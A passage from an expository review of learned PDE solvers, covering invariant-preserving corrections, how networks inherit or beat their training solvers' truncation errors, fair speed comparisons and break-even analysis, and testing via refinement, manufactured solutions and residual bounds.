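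Later measurements limit the claim. *On conditional diffusion models for PDE simulations* (2024) found that PDE-Refiner captured the short waves best at the start of a KS run but greatly overestimated them as the run moved away from its initial state. *PDESpectralRefiner* (2025) describes the opposite risk, output that is too weak at all wavelengths, and proposes noise whose strength depends on wavelength. *Bias-Constrained Diffusion Schedules for PDE Emulations* (2026) confirms that PDE-Refiner had the lowest one-step error and the longest accurate rollouts on KS, but finds it less effective on the other benchmarks because its noise levels are fixed in advance. That study tunes the noise to each data set and adds a form of multi-step training that takes little compute, which improved short-term accuracy and long-run stability.

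### Constraints and corrections during the run

A designer can also limit the kinds of error the network makes. McGreivy and Hakim (2023), in *Invariant preservation in machine learned PDE solvers via error correction*, argue that a learned solver on a coarse grid cannot guarantee the exact solution, so they correct each update to preserve invariants of the PDE, such as total mass or energy.

Burgers' equation without viscosity shows how such a correction can work. Flux form keeps the total of u constant, but a sawtooth can still grow, because its ups and downs cancel in the total. The sum of squares does detect it. If Fᵢ₊½ is the flux from cell i to cell i + 1, it changes half the sum of u², times the cell width, at the rate

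R = Σ Fᵢ₊½ (uᵢ₊₁ − uᵢ).

The true equation never increases this quantity. Whenever R is positive, the program can therefore replace the network's flux by

Fᵢ₊½ − R (uᵢ₊₁ − uᵢ) / Σ (uⱼ₊₁ − uⱼ)²,

which makes the rate exactly zero. The added flux is a diffusion just strong enough to cancel the spurious growth. With accurate time-stepping the solution stays bounded, whatever the network outputs. The correction does not put a vortex or a shock in the right place, so it prevents a blow-up without improving the trajectory much. For statistics, it fixes the invariant but not how the energy divides among wavelengths. *FluxNet* (2026) builds conservation and bounds on the solution into the network and adds pushforward training to slow the remaining errors.

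Another approach uses the equation itself to correct the prediction at each step. *PhysicsCorrect* (Huang and Perdikaris, 2026) computes how far a predicted state is from satisfying a discretised form of the PDE and solves a linear system for the change that would remove the mismatch. On a 64 × 64 turbulent flow, FNO, U-Net and transformer emulators all diverged from the reference during 1,000 steps, and all three stayed accurate with the correction. The correction increased the FNO's time for 200 steps from 0.69 to 0.90 seconds, or by 30%, although the abstract gives an overhead below 5%.

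The network probably deserves little of the credit. Their discretisation makes the mismatch linear in the new state v, so it has the form Av − b, where b depends only on the old state. Correcting a prediction û gives

û − A⁻¹(Aû − b) = A⁻¹b,

and û cancels. The corrected step is simply a step of the classical scheme, and its stability comes from there. One of their own experiments fits this reading. When they allowed for the reference solution's own mismatch, the one-step error fell from 0.0033% to 0.00006%, near the limit of single-precision arithmetic. On the nonlinear form used for the KS equation the cancellation is only approximate, and the correction still kept the pattern of the solution over 1,000 steps. The stored inverse matrix has about 17 million entries for a 64 × 64 grid and 4.3 billion for 256 × 256.

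*Model-Agnostic Knowledge Guided Correction for Improved Neural Surrogate Rollout* (2025) calls a conventional simulator for about 30% of the steps and uses a network for the rest. On a two-dimensional flow it had a much lower cumulative error than PDE-Refiner or a U-Net trained over 20 steps. The simulator calls limit the speed-up over the simulator alone to about 3.3 times, however fast the network is.

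### Classical stability for nonlinear equations

For a linear scheme, any bound on the growth of the solution also applies to the error, because the error obeys the same equation. Von Neumann's test therefore determines before any run whether errors can grow without bound. For nonlinear equations, small errors can grow even when the solution stays bounded. If a scheme keeps the sum of squares of the solution values from growing, the solution cannot blow up, but two solutions that start close together can still move away from each other, as they must in a chaotic flow.

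A local test, which freezes the coefficients or computes a network's Jacobian at one state, can miss error growth over several steps. Suppose one step sends the error (x, y) to (2y, 0) and the next sends it to (0, 2x). Both matrices have only zero eigenvalues, but the two steps together turn (0, 1) into (0, 4). Ainslie and colleagues base their estimates on a single state and leave the question of how the Jacobian changes during a run to future work.

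A classical scheme can still converge at any fixed time as long as the true solution stays smooth. In a chaotic flow, the constant in the error bound grows like exp(σT), which is about 22,000 for σ = 0.1 and T = 100, but a user can offset this growth with a finer grid or a higher-order scheme. A user can't do the same with a learned solver, because its ε is fixed when training ends. Neither theory predicts much about long-run statistics, so these have to be measured.

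Li and colleagues measured one such statistic, the probability that a patch of intense vorticity covers at least 0.5% of the domain. They compared it with the reference for each starting state and time, and averaged overestimates and underestimates separately. The table gives both averages as percentages of the true average frequency.

| Solver | Net error | Overestimates | Underestimates |
|---|---|---|---|
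| Classical simulation, coarse 64 × 64 grid | −0.01 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| U-Net, input of one past frame | +0.4 | 41.3 | 40.9 |
| U-Net, input of four past frames | −60.4 | 11.1 | 71.4 |
| The same, trained over eight steps | −44.3 | 17.1 | 61.4 |
| PDE-Refiner | +0.4 | 36.7 | 36.3 |
| DySLIM, trained to match long-run statistics | +17.2 | 54.3 | 37.1 |

Training over eight steps reduced the underestimates, but the U-Net was still far from the truth. PDE-Refiner had the smallest total of over- and underestimates among the learned solvers, 73%, compared with 15% for the coarse classical simulation. PDE-Refiner's overall frequency was almost exactly right, but only because its errors for different starting states and times cancelled. For one starting state, intense vortices persisted in some copies of the classical solver's simulation but not in others. Ten of the eleven learned configurations predicted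 none of the persistent vortices. The eleventh predicted all of them, but it also predicted vortices about 70% of the time in copies that had none.

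## Does a learned solver inherit the errors of its training solver?

Nearly all the training data in the earlier examples came from classical simulations, which have truncation errors. Data from an upwind scheme, for example, contain numerical diffusion. We might expect a network fitted to these data to reproduce the diffusion and to be no more accurate than the solver. One study found that networks do absorb such errors, sometimes with disastrous results. Another found networks more accurate than their training solver.

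### Truncation error in the training target

Mohan, Chattopadhyay and Miller (2024), in *What You See is Not What You Get*, studied models that keep the known terms of an equation in classical form and let a network supply an unknown one. Their first example is the viscous Burgers equation, with the diffusion term νuₓₓ as the unknown. The solver that produced the training data computed

uₜ = (−u uₓ + τ₁) + (νuₓₓ + τ₂),

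where τ₁ and τ₂ are the truncation errors of its formulas for advection and diffusion. The model computes

uₜ = (−u uₓ + τ₃) + N(u),

where τ₃ is the truncation error of the model's own advection formula and N is the network. If the model fits the data perfectly, the two right-hand sides are equal, so

N(u) = νuₓₓ + τ₂ + (τ₁ − τ₃).

If the model uses the same advection formula as the solver that generated the training data, the truncation errors τ₁ and τ₃ cancel, and the network learns only diffusion as that solver computed it. Otherwise, the network also learns the difference between the two errors, although it is meant to represent diffusion.

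The same effect occurs in time when a network learns rates that offset the Euler method's error at one time step. *On Numerical Integration in Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2022) uses the term "inverse modified differential equation" for the perturbed equation that such a network learns, by analogy with the modified equation of classical analysis. Networks trained through Euler, midpoint and Runge–Kutta integrators all followed this equation closely. Krishnapriyan and colleagues also found the effect in a method that fits an equation by choosing terms from a fixed list, without a network.

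### Matched and mismatched formulas

In the Burgers experiments, the solver that generated the training data used a first-order backward difference for advection and a sixth-order central formula for diffusion, on 100 points across a domain of length 2π with ν = 0.03. The matched model used the same backward difference for advection, while the mismatched model used a sixth-order central formula, which is far more accurate for smooth solutions. Both models had the same small network, trained on a single run that started from a step of height 2.

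The numerical diffusion of the backward difference adds an extra viscosity of uh/2. Where u = 2, this is 0.063, about twice the real viscosity. The matched model's advection formula produces this extra viscosity automatically, but in the mismatched model the network has to supply it. The extra viscosity grows with u, reaching 0.31 for a step of height 10, and the training run contains no heights above 2.

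The mismatched model produced ripples even on its training run. Mohan and colleagues then tested both models on initial steps with heights from 3 to 15. The matched model misplaced the shock and its error rose steadily with step height, but it kept the general shape of the profile. The mismatched model oscillated across the whole domain at height 10 and blew up at 13.

Part of this failure has a simpler explanation. A settled shock of height 2 is 4ν/2 = 0.06 thick, about one grid cell, and a central formula produces ripples at a shock this thin even with the correct diffusion. The group checked that none of their combinations of formulas was unstable, but a stable scheme can still produce ripples.

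They also conclude that the starting state is a separate source of discretisation error, because truncation errors depend on the derivatives of u and the network was trained on only one run. This is true, but νuₓₓ also depends on the derivatives of u, and the network learned it from the same run. A fully connected network trained on heights up to 2 would probably extrapolate badly to 15 even if its training data had no discretisation error.

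Their second equation is a Korteweg–de Vries model of tsunamis near the equator that includes an effect of the Earth's rotation. The network supplies the transport term and a classical formula supplies the third derivative. The solver that generated the training data used second-order formulas, whose error in the third derivative is (h²/4) times the fifth derivative, where h is the grid spacing. They trained two models, one with the same second-order formula and one with a sixth-order formula, each on one run to predict the state after 100 steps. They then changed the wavelength of the starting wave. The model with the sixth-order formula had the larger error throughout, and its instabilities grew as the wavelength moved away from the training value. Using a more accurate formula for a known term can therefore make such a model worse if the data come from a less accurate scheme.

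Mohan and colleagues propose checking a trained model, without further reference solutions, by computing the eigenvalues of its Jacobian, which measure how fast small errors grow. On the Burgers training run, the matched model's largest eigenvalue stayed near 1 up to the final time of 0.5, while the mismatched model's eigenvalues rose above 1 between times 0.1 and 0.15 and jumped at about 0.2. For the tsunami model, they computed the eigenvalues over all 100 steps together. On the training run, the largest was about 20 for the matched model and 60 for the mismatched one, equivalent to average growth of 3.0% and 4.2% per step. For the longest test wave, the mismatched model's largest eigenvalue reached about 300.

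The eigenvalues ranked the two models correctly for both equations. That is encouraging but limited evidence, since there were only two models per equation.

### A stencil that beats its training solver

Koehler and Thuerey (2025), in *Neural Emulator Superiority*, trained emulators on data from deliberately inaccurate solvers and scored them against better ones. Their superiority ratio after n steps is

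ξₙ = (emulator's average error) / (training solver's average error),

with both errors measured against the better reference. A ratio below 1 means that the emulator is more accurate than the solver that produced its training data.

Their simplest example is linear advection. The training solver is the implicit upwind scheme, which takes its one-sided difference at the new time and so has to solve a system of equations at every step. If the flow crosses r grid cells per step, the scheme multiplies a wave with scaled wavenumber θ by

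1 / (1 + r − r exp(−iθ)),

while the exact factor is exp(−irθ). The emulator is a stencil with two fitted numbers. Each new value is a times the old value at the same point plus b times the old value one point upstream, so a step multiplies the wave by a + b exp(−iθ).

Suppose the training data contain only one wave, with θ = ψ. Matching the two factors there gives one complex equation for two real unknowns, with the solution

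b = r/D and a = (1 − r + 4rs²)/D,

where s = sin(ψ/2) and D = 1 + 4r(1 + r)s². For r = 0.5 and ψ = 0.25, this gives a = 0.507 and b = 0.478. The table shows how the stencil and its training solver treat other waves. The exact solution loses no height.

| θ | Height lost per step, training solver | Height lost per step, stencil | Speed error, training solver | Speed error, stencil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
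| 0.125 | 0.6% | 1.7% | −0.8% | −3.0% |
| 0.25 (training wave) | 2.3% | 2.3% | −3.0% | −3.0% |
| 0.5 | 8.1% | 4.5% | −11% | −3.1% |
| 1 | 23% | 13.5% | −34% | −3.3% |
| 2 | 43% | 47% | −74% | −4.7% |

The stencil reproduces the training solver's error at the training wave but cannot do so at other waves. In the implicit scheme, each new value depends on every value upstream, and the amplification factor is a reciprocal that no choice of a and b can match at all wavelengths. Away from the training wave, the stencil's errors come from its own form, which is the same as that of the explicit upwind scheme. The explicit scheme is more accurate than the implicit scheme on most of these waves.

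The stencil is less accurate than the training solver on waves longer than the training wave. Since a + b is 0.985, it removes 1.5% of a constant state at every step. The one-parameter stencil fitted at a single scale has a similar fault. The stencil's advantage on shorter waves also fades with time. At θ = 0.5, the superiority ratio for the wave's height rises from 0.56 after one step to 0.65 after ten and 0.92 after fifty, because by then both schemes have lost most of the wave.

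If the training solver is the explicit upwind scheme, the fit returns a = 1 − r and b = r. The stencil then reproduces the solver exactly, including its errors, and the ratio is 1.

More varied training data also reduce the advantage. Koehler and Thuerey tested the stencil on a wave with five periods across the domain. The ratio was 0.57 after training on a wave with one period. It rose to 0.81 after training on waves with one to five periods, 1.00 with one to seven and 2.30 with one to twenty. When the stencil has to fit many waves at once, its two numbers are a compromise between them, and the training solver's largest errors influence those numbers more.

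### Diffusion and Poisson's equation

Koehler and Thuerey found the same pattern for diffusion. The training solver was again implicit, and the emulator was an explicit scheme whose only fitted parameter was the strength of diffusion. Köhler's doctoral thesis, *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back* (2026), includes this work and gives an example in which the emulator was fitted at about seven grid points per wavelength. With those settings, a wave with θ = 2 should keep 37% of its height after one step, but it keeps 59% with the training solver and 41% with the emulator.

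For Poisson's equation, −uₓₓ = f, the emulator is more accurate than its training solver on waves longer than the one it was fitted to. The training solver is a relaxation method stopped before the long waves have converged. After ten sweeps from a zero starting guess, it has found 99.8% of the discrete solution for a wave with θ = 1 but only 27% for one with θ = 0.25. The emulator is the exact discrete formula times one fitted number. Fitted at θ = 1, that number is 0.998, so the emulator also finds 99.8% of the solution at θ = 0.25. In all three examples, the emulator is more accurate than its training solver where the solver's errors are large and the emulator's form cannot reproduce them.

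### Networks in place of the stencil

Koehler and Thuerey then trained networks with about 30,000 weights on single steps of advection, using starting states that contained only a wave with one period. On new waves of the same kind, nearly every network design became more accurate than its training solver after a few steps, even when that solver was the explicit upwind scheme. The networks were no more accurate than the solver on the first step, which they had learned to copy, but their errors grew more slowly over later steps.

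On initial conditions with one to five periods, only a convolutional network with local filters generalised as well as the fitted stencil. The FNO and the transformer generalised much worse, even though both combine information from the whole domain.

The effect was stronger in networks limited to fewer nearby cells or Fourier modes. The flow crossed three cells per step. After ten steps, a convolutional network with a reach of four cells had a superiority ratio of 0.73, compared with 0.82 for one with a reach of eleven. An FNO with two Fourier modes reached 0.59, and one with twelve reached 0.88. These ratios start at 1.00 on the first step, so the test waves may have resembled the training waves. If so, the results concern how error grows over repeated steps, not how the networks perform on unseen waves.

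The last test used Burgers' equation on 60 grid points. An implicit scheme for this equation has to solve a nonlinear system at each step because the flow speed is itself unknown. The training solver avoided this by using the speeds from the start of the step, which made shocks move wrongly. The reference solver repeated the calculation until the speeds agreed. A U-Net trained only on the first two frames, before any shock had formed, moved shocks more accurately than its training solver for the first few steps. The ratio of its error to the training solver's error fell to 0.86 by the third step and passed 1 after the seventh.

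The shortcut's one-step error is largest when the shock forms, so the smooth training frames contained relatively little of the error that the U-Net later avoided. The reference uses the same first-order upwind formula on the same 60 points as the training solver, so the test shows that the U-Net corrected the shortcut, but not that it came closer to the exact solution of Burgers' equation.

A better training solver removed the advantage. When the solver ran two iterations per step instead of one, the U-Net's best ratio was 0.97, and with three or four iterations it never fell below 1. The ratio also depended on the network's design. After ten steps, the median ratio was 0.65 for a convolutional network with widely spaced filters and 0.81 for an ordinary one, but 1.68 for the transformer, which was less accurate than the training solver from the second step onwards.

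### The form of the model decides what it copies

The findings of Mohan's and Koehler's groups are compatible. Training selects the model closest to the training solver among those that the chosen form allows. If that form can represent the solver's truncation error, the trained model inherits it. Otherwise, the model has the errors of its own form instead, which may be smaller or larger.

Mohan and colleagues used a fully connected network, which has separate weights for every grid point and can represent almost any function of the state, including the difference between two truncation errors. A two-point stencil cannot represent the implicit scheme's reciprocal. The transformer's failure on Burgers' equation fits this explanation, since the transformer's design assumes little about how neighbouring points are related. The two studies differ in other ways, including the amount of training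 data, so this explanation is an interpretation rather than the result of a controlled comparison.

Very small errors in a training solver hardly matter. Köhler reports in a thesis that emulators typically reach errors of about 1%, and about 0.1% at best, so a network can't reproduce a solver error far below that level. When a solver with an iterative step runs inside the training loop, Köhler therefore starts with very few iterations and adds more only when the validation error stops improving. Networks trained this way reached the same final accuracy with up to 86% fewer solver iterations in total.

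### Scores against the training solver

Many benchmarks use the same solver to produce both the training data and the reference solutions. A low error on such a benchmark shows that a network agrees with that solver, but the network may still solve the PDE inaccurately. For the advection example, the table shows how much the error against the solver and the error against the exact solution can differ after one step, for a wave with θ = 1 and r = 0.5.

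| Solver | Error against the training solver | Error against the exact solution |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect copy of the training solver | 0 | 27.5% |
| Fitted stencil | 20.5% | 13.6% |
| Exact solver | 35.7% | 0 |

The two measures rank the solvers in opposite orders, and a benchmark based on the training solver would put the exact solver last.

In their Burgers tests, Mohan and colleagues scored both models against the solver that produced the data. As their equations are written, that solver multiplies u by a difference instead of taking the difference of a flux, so it doesn't conserve the total of u and can move shocks at the wrong speed. We can estimate from the leading truncation error that a shock of height 2 moves at about 0.8 instead of 1, and one of height 10 at about 3.1 instead of 5. These estimates are rough because the shock is only about one cell thick. Still, the matched model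 scored better mainly because it reproduced the data solver, and a model that moved shocks at the right speed would have scored worse.

Köhler lists five roles that a classical solver can play in a study of learned solvers. It can produce the training data, provide the reference solution, run inside the training loop, resemble the network's design, or serve as the competitor for speed and accuracy. In a fixed published data set such as PDEBench, the solver that made the data is also the reference and the competitor. Users cannot change it, so they cannot tell whether a network has learned the equation or the solver's errors. Köhler recommends that benchmarks provide a more accurate reference and a program that generates data, not just a stored data set.

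Reference accuracy also matters when no solver produced the training data. *PINNeval* (2026) evaluates physics-informed neural networks, which represent a solution directly and learn it by reducing the PDE residual. The commonly used reference solutions for Burgers' equation and the Allen–Cahn equation are accurate only to about 0.001%, which is too coarse to measure the errors these networks now reach. For a Rayleigh–Taylor flow, the smallest reported error is 0.86% and the estimated error of the reference is 0.45%, so the true error could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 1.3%.

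### Data from several solvers

Developers of PDE foundation models combine simulations from many solvers, each with its own truncation errors. Mohan and colleagues compare this to an adversarial attack, in which changes too small for people to notice make an image classifier fail. Two solvers can produce solutions that look identical but give a network different terms to learn. Mohan and colleagues raise this as a concern but did not test it with a mixed data set.

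Suppose half the training samples come from the explicit upwind scheme and half from the implicit one, with r = 0.5. For a wave with θ = 0.5, the explicit scheme removes 3.1% of the height per step and the implicit scheme 8.1%. If a network receives the same state with both answers, the squared loss is smallest at their average, which removes 5.6%. Averaging helps in the diffusion example, where the explicit scheme damps short waves too strongly and the implicit scheme too weakly, so their errors partly cancel. But if the states differ, for example because the implicit scheme's solutions are smoother, a flexible network could distinguish the two solvers' states and reproduce each solver's errors.

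Mixed data can also have gaps. *PDEformer-2* (2025), a paper on a foundation model for two-dimensional PDEs, notes that solvers sometimes fail on difficult cases, which then drop out of the training set, and that the cause of failure may differ between solvers. Developers could repair each data set separately, but designing networks that tolerate such flaws would take less work. The choice of equations and settings in that model's training data limited its performance far more than the missing cases did.

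*The Symbol of the Surrogate* (2026) proposes a direct way to measure what a network has learned from its training solver. It compares the network's one-step response with both the exact solution and the training scheme, which separates two kinds of error that an ordinary benchmark score combines. It also compares results for two training schemes. Errors from the network's design should appear with both schemes and cancel when one result is subtracted from the other, leaving the errors that come from the data.

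## How should a learned solver be tested, and against what?

People accept the risks of a learned solver mainly because it is fast. Its apparent speed depends on the classical method used for comparison, which the solver's developers usually choose. A test should therefore begin by comparing the solver's computing time with that of the best classical method for the problem, at equal accuracy.

### The classical competitor

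Many speed claims compare a network with the solver that produced its training data. That solver is usually far more accurate than the network, but it can run faster at lower accuracy. Suppose a second-order solver computes a two-dimensional flow with an error of 0.01%, and a network has an error of 1%. The solver can also reach 1% on a grid ten times coarser in each direction with a tenth as many time steps, which takes a thousandth of the work. A network that runs a thousand times faster than the original simulation is therefore no faster than the solver at the same accuracy.

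McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, measured how often learned solvers are compared unfairly with standard methods. They searched for every paper up to April 2023 that used machine learning to solve a PDE from fluid mechanics and compared the solver's speed with that of a standard method. They found 82, of which 76 claimed to beat the standard method. They counted a comparison as fair if it was made at equal accuracy or equal running time, and against a standard method that is efficient for the problem. Of the 76 papers, 60 (79%) broke at least one of these rules, two were doubtful and 14 passed. The papers that passed tended to report smaller gains.

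They then repeated ten of the results with stronger classical methods. The learned solver lost in seven.

| Learned solver | Problem | Original claim | Against a stronger method |
|---|---|---|---|
| FNO | 2D flow | Up to 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| DeepONet | 1D advection | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Kochkov and colleagues' turbulence solver | 2D flow | 40 to 80 times faster | Slightly slower |
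| Bar-Sinai and colleagues' stencils | Burgers | 4 to 8 times fewer grid values | 2 to 4 times fewer |
| Hsieh and colleagues' learned iteration | Poisson | 2 to 3 times faster | 1,000 times slower |

The FNO's claimed speedup was measured against the solver that generated its training data, on a 256 × 256 grid. McGreivy and Hakim matched the FNO's accuracy on a laptop, using a discontinuous Galerkin scheme with 7 × 7 cells. Kochkov and colleagues did compare their turbulence solver with a finite-volume scheme at equal accuracy, but a pseudo-spectral method, which represents the flow by Fourier modes, was over 80 times faster than that scheme on a graphics processor. Kochkov's team found a similar advantage when it ran its own spectral code on different hardware.

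Spectral methods work so well here because the flow is smooth and the domain is a periodic square. They would not work as well for flow round a building or for a shock, so the corrected figure removes the speed claim for this benchmark but leaves it open for harder problems. McGreivy and Hakim mostly chose highly cited papers on simple one- and two-dimensional problems, where strong classical methods are easiest to find.

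They also looked for signs that researchers leave out bad results. Only four of the 82 papers reported that the learned solver was worse. In a wider sample of 232 abstracts that mentioned results, 220 mentioned only positive ones and none mentioned only negative ones. They also examined 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, which are much slower than classical solvers on problems of this kind. Only seven of these papers gave the difference in speed anywhere, while 61 of the 76 reviewed papers with a favourable result gave it in the abstract. The contrast is somewhat unfair, because the review included only papers that compared speeds, but it is still striking that the other 53 left the difference out.

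McGreivy and Hakim emailed the reviewed papers' authors and received 15 replies about 23 papers. The authors agreed with the review's judgements in seven replies and disagreed in six, and McGreivy and Hakim changed seven table entries as a result.

### How many solves repay the training?

Even a fair speed comparison leaves out the computation spent before the first prediction. McGreivy and Hakim proposed a formula for this, and Zhang, Marwah and colleagues (2026), in *Breakeven complexity*, turned it into a practical test. Let B be the time spent on generating data and training, c the network's time per solve, and C the time per solve of the cheapest classical run with the same error. The network pays for itself after

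N = B / (C − c)

solves. If c is larger than C, it never does.

Zhang and colleagues ran everything on the same type of graphics processor and measured elapsed time. For small time budgets, they tried many ways of dividing the time between simulations and training, then extrapolated the best division to larger budgets. They coarsened the classical solver until its error just matched the network's. The table shows their results for FFNO, an efficient version of the FNO, at the largest budget for each problem.

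| Problem | Time per full simulation | Budget B | Network's average error | Solves to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, periodic | 0.04 s | 64,000 s | 0.14% | 1.6 million |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky (KS), 2D | 0.07 s | 64,000 s | 0.18% | 7.3 million |
| Gray–Scott reaction | 0.48 s | 64,000 s | 3.9% | 396,000 |
| Flow past several obstacles | 137 s | 420,000 s | 11% | 3,068 |

A user who needs less accuracy breaks even sooner. On the Navier–Stokes problem, the smallest POSEIDON model had an error of 0.59% with a budget of 1,000 seconds and broke even after 28,000 solves. With 64,000 seconds, its error fell to 0.01%, but the break-even point rose to 1.5 million solves.

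The budget leaves out the pretraining of foundation models, which Zhang and colleagues treat as shared among many users, and tuning, the trial runs that find good training settings. In the obstacle problem, about 1,250 simulations used 41% of the budget and a single training run used the rest. If a user needed ten such runs to find good settings, the break-even point would rise from 3,068 to about 19,400 solves.

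For problems that take little compute, the fixed overhead of the classical program also matters. In the data set published with *Breakeven complexity*, a coarse classical solver takes 0.033 seconds with 60 points per side, for an error of 0.9%, and 0.021 seconds with 10 points per side. Using 36 times fewer points cuts the run time by only 37%, so most of the run time on such grids doesn't depend on the number of points. A program with less overhead would raise the break-even point.

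Zhang and colleagues are more optimistic than McGreivy and Hakim, because the break-even point fell as problems became harder. Their clearest evidence comes from the KS equation. With the same budget and an error near 0.2% in every case, FFNO never broke even in one dimension, but it did so after 7.3 million solves in two dimensions and 94,000 in three. The compute needed by classical solvers grows faster with dimension than the compute needed by the network.

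The obstacle flows are weaker evidence. Dividing the budget by the break-even point gives a saving of 137 seconds per solve, which is the full time of the reference simulation. The "coarsened" competitor was therefore the reference solver at practically full resolution, because a slightly coarser run differed from the reference by more than the network did. Vortices form behind the obstacles, and a small change in their timing causes a large pointwise error. But if slight coarsening changes the answer by more than 11%, the reference itself may be as far from the exact solution. Zhang and colleagues trained and scored the network on the same reference, which favours the network. The break-even point was lowest in the range of highest Reynolds numbers, at 2,510 solves, but FFNO's error there was 28%. Its worst error on any obstacle flow was 545%, while predicting zero everywhere gives 100%.

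Defenders of learned solvers point to uses where these objections matter less. An engineer who optimises a design, infers hidden properties from measurements or propagates uncertainty may need many thousands of solves. In real-time control, the answer has to arrive before a deadline, so time spent on training beforehand is irrelevant, and the learned solver should be compared with the most accurate classical run that meets the deadline. Some problems have no good classical solver. For example, a grid with 100 points in each of ten dimensions has 10²⁰ points. McGreivy and Hakim excluded very high-dimensional equations and weather from their review, and suggest that researchers aim for problems that are impossible or extremely tedious to solve with standard methods.

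However, the many-query argument is weakened by the fact that an optimiser searches for unusual designs, which tend to fall outside the training data. Zhang and colleagues tested no such cases.

### Refinement, known solutions and sweeps

The usual refinement study isn't enough for a learned scheme, since the three-point stencil we fitted to a single wave converged smoothly to the wrong slope. The tester therefore has to keep the trained weights fixed, refine well beyond the training grid, and compare each result with an independent solution. The time step needs its own refinement study, because a model can cancel its integrator's error only at the time step used in training.

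Refinement can also test an equation that a program has inferred from data. Suppose the data come from an upwind scheme for advection at speed 1 with a true viscosity of 0.001, and the flow crosses half a cell per time step. With a grid spacing of h = 0.01, numerical diffusion adds 0.0025, so a program that estimates derivatives accurately will infer a viscosity of 0.0035. Regenerating the data on finer grids exposes the mistake. The inferred viscosity falls to 0.00225 at h = 0.005 and 0.001625 at h = 0.0025. The excess halves each time, so extrapolating to h = 0 gives 0.001. Solving the inferred equation on finer grids would not expose the mistake, because the solutions converge smoothly to those of the wrong equation.

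Refining the grid on which we solve the inferred equation does catch a different mistake, a viscosity with the wrong sign. If noise in the data makes the inferred viscosity −0.0001, a wave with wavenumber k grows at a rate of 0.0001k² instead of decaying. The shortest wave on a grid with spacing h = 0.01 grows at a rate of about 10 per unit time, so a short run could look fine, but the rate rises to about 1,000 on a grid ten times finer.

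Developers of methods for inferring PDEs seldom check extrapolation or physical consistency. Mathevon, Cherfaoui and colleagues (2026) examined 36 such methods in *On the post-hoc Evaluation of PDE Discovery*. Developers had checked prediction accuracy for 27 of them and agreement with a known true equation for 23. In experiments with two methods on four equations, including tests of extrapolation and physical consistency could reverse the ranking of the inferred equations. The group proposes PDE-CHECK, a protocol that selects tests according to what the user has: the true equation, data from later times or other initial states, or physical knowledge such as a conservation law. They add that almost nobody checks whether an inferred equation can be solved numerically.

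The method of manufactured solutions gives an exact answer without a reference solver. The tester picks a function and works out which source term would make it a solution. For Burgers' equation, take u = sin φ with φ = k(x − t). Substituting this into the equation gives

f = uₜ + u uₓ − ν uₓₓ = k cos φ (sin φ − 1) + νk² sin φ.

The tester adds f to the right-hand side, runs the solver and compares the result with sin φ. Increasing k moves the test from well-resolved waves to poorly resolved ones, so a plot of the error against θ = kh shows the scales at which the fit is accurate. This works well for fitted stencils, because the network takes only u as input and ordinary code adds the source. The test can't be used on an emulator that has no input for a source.

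If a classical solver fails on a smooth manufactured solution with a fine grid, the code has a bug. A learned solver may also fail because the solution is unlike its training data. Including some manufactured solutions that resemble the training data helps distinguish these causes.

Sweeps over parameters and boundary conditions should hold out whole ranges of values, because random held-out samples fall inside the range covered by the training data. They should continue past the training limits until the solver fails, so that users know where failure begins. Each point in the sweep needs several training runs, because losses in the 750-network stress test varied widely between runs of the same design. The results should include absolute and worst-case errors as well as averages.

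Rankings of designs can also depend on the test conditions. In *Diagnosing Epistemic Uncertainty in Neural Operators*, Yen, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained about 46,000 networks of four designs on two problems, varying the starting weights, the training functions and the output points. For their Allen–Cahn problem, they chose each solution first and computed its source from the equation, which avoided reference-solver error. FNOs did best on dense regular grids. With few, randomly placed output points, some DeepONet variants did better, partly because an FNO needs its data interpolated to a regular grid. On regular grids in the Allen–Cahn problem, the starting weights accounted for over 80% of the variation in the FNO's average error, so a benchmark based on one training run may mostly reflect chance.

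The American Society of Mechanical Engineers' V&V 20 standard (2009), for simulations of fluid flow and heat transfer, requires users to estimate the numerical error, normally by grid refinement, before they compare a simulation with an experiment. For a learned solver, that estimate would miss the errors that come from imperfect fitting and from inputs unlike the training data, so the user has to estimate those separately.

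### The residual as an error estimate

Tests before use can't cover every input, so users also need to check each prediction. If the equation is known, the obvious check is the residual, the amount by which the prediction fails to satisfy the equation.

A prediction with a smaller residual can have a larger error. For example, the equation −uₓₓ = f between 0 and 1, with u = 0 at both ends, has the solution u = sin πx when f = π² sin πx. The prediction 0.9 sin πx has an error of 10% and a residual 10% as large as f. The prediction sin πx + 0.01 sin 10πx has an error of only 1%, but its residual is as large as f because taking two derivatives magnifies short ripples.

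A small residual can also occur with a large error. The equation −uₓₓ − κ²u = f describes a string driven at a steady frequency, which resonates at κ = π. Let κ = 3.1 and let the solution be sin 2πx. The prediction sin 2πx + 0.5 sin πx has an error of 50% but a residual of only 0.4% of f, because the false term is nearly a free vibration of the string and adds little to the residual.

An inequality in *NPSolver* (2026) covers both cases. For a linear system Au = b with a symmetric positive definite matrix, the size of the residual is at least the smallest eigenvalue of A times the size of the error, and at most the largest eigenvalue times that size. In the string example, the smallest eigenvalue is π² − 3.1², or 0.26, and the residual's height is 0.13. The error can therefore be as large as 0.13/0.26 = 0.5, which is its actual size. So the residual bounds the error once the user knows how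 strongly the equation amplifies errors. *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* (2026) points out that classical methods come with stability estimates linking the residual to the error, while a network trained to reduce the residual at chosen points does not.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in practice in *Error-Conditioned Neural Solvers*. Methods that minimize the residual at run time reached low residuals but left large errors for short sound waves and turbulent flow. The group instead gives a network the residual as a map of where the prediction is wrong, and trains the network to move closer to true solutions. On a sound-wave problem, this network brought the residual to the same low level from starting guesses whose residuals differed by seven orders of magnitude. The solution errors did not converge in the same way, so a user could not have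 told good results from bad ones from the residual alone.

On a coarse grid, the program computes the residual with a discrete formula that has its own error, so even the exact solution has a nonzero residual. Near a shock thinner than a cell, a fitted stencil that is more accurate than the classical formula would have a larger residual.

*NPSolver* gives a better estimate for linear systems. The program runs K steps of a classical iteration from the network's answer and measures how far the answer moves. If each step multiplies the size of the error by ρ < 1, the true error lies between the movement divided by 1 + ρᴷ and the movement divided by 1 − ρᴷ. When the iteration cuts the error tenfold per step, one step estimates the error to within about 11%. A slow iteration doesn't give a useful estimate. For example, 100 unweighted Jacobi sweeps on 100 cells reduce the longest wave in the error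 by only about 4.8%, so the true error could be about 21 times the movement.

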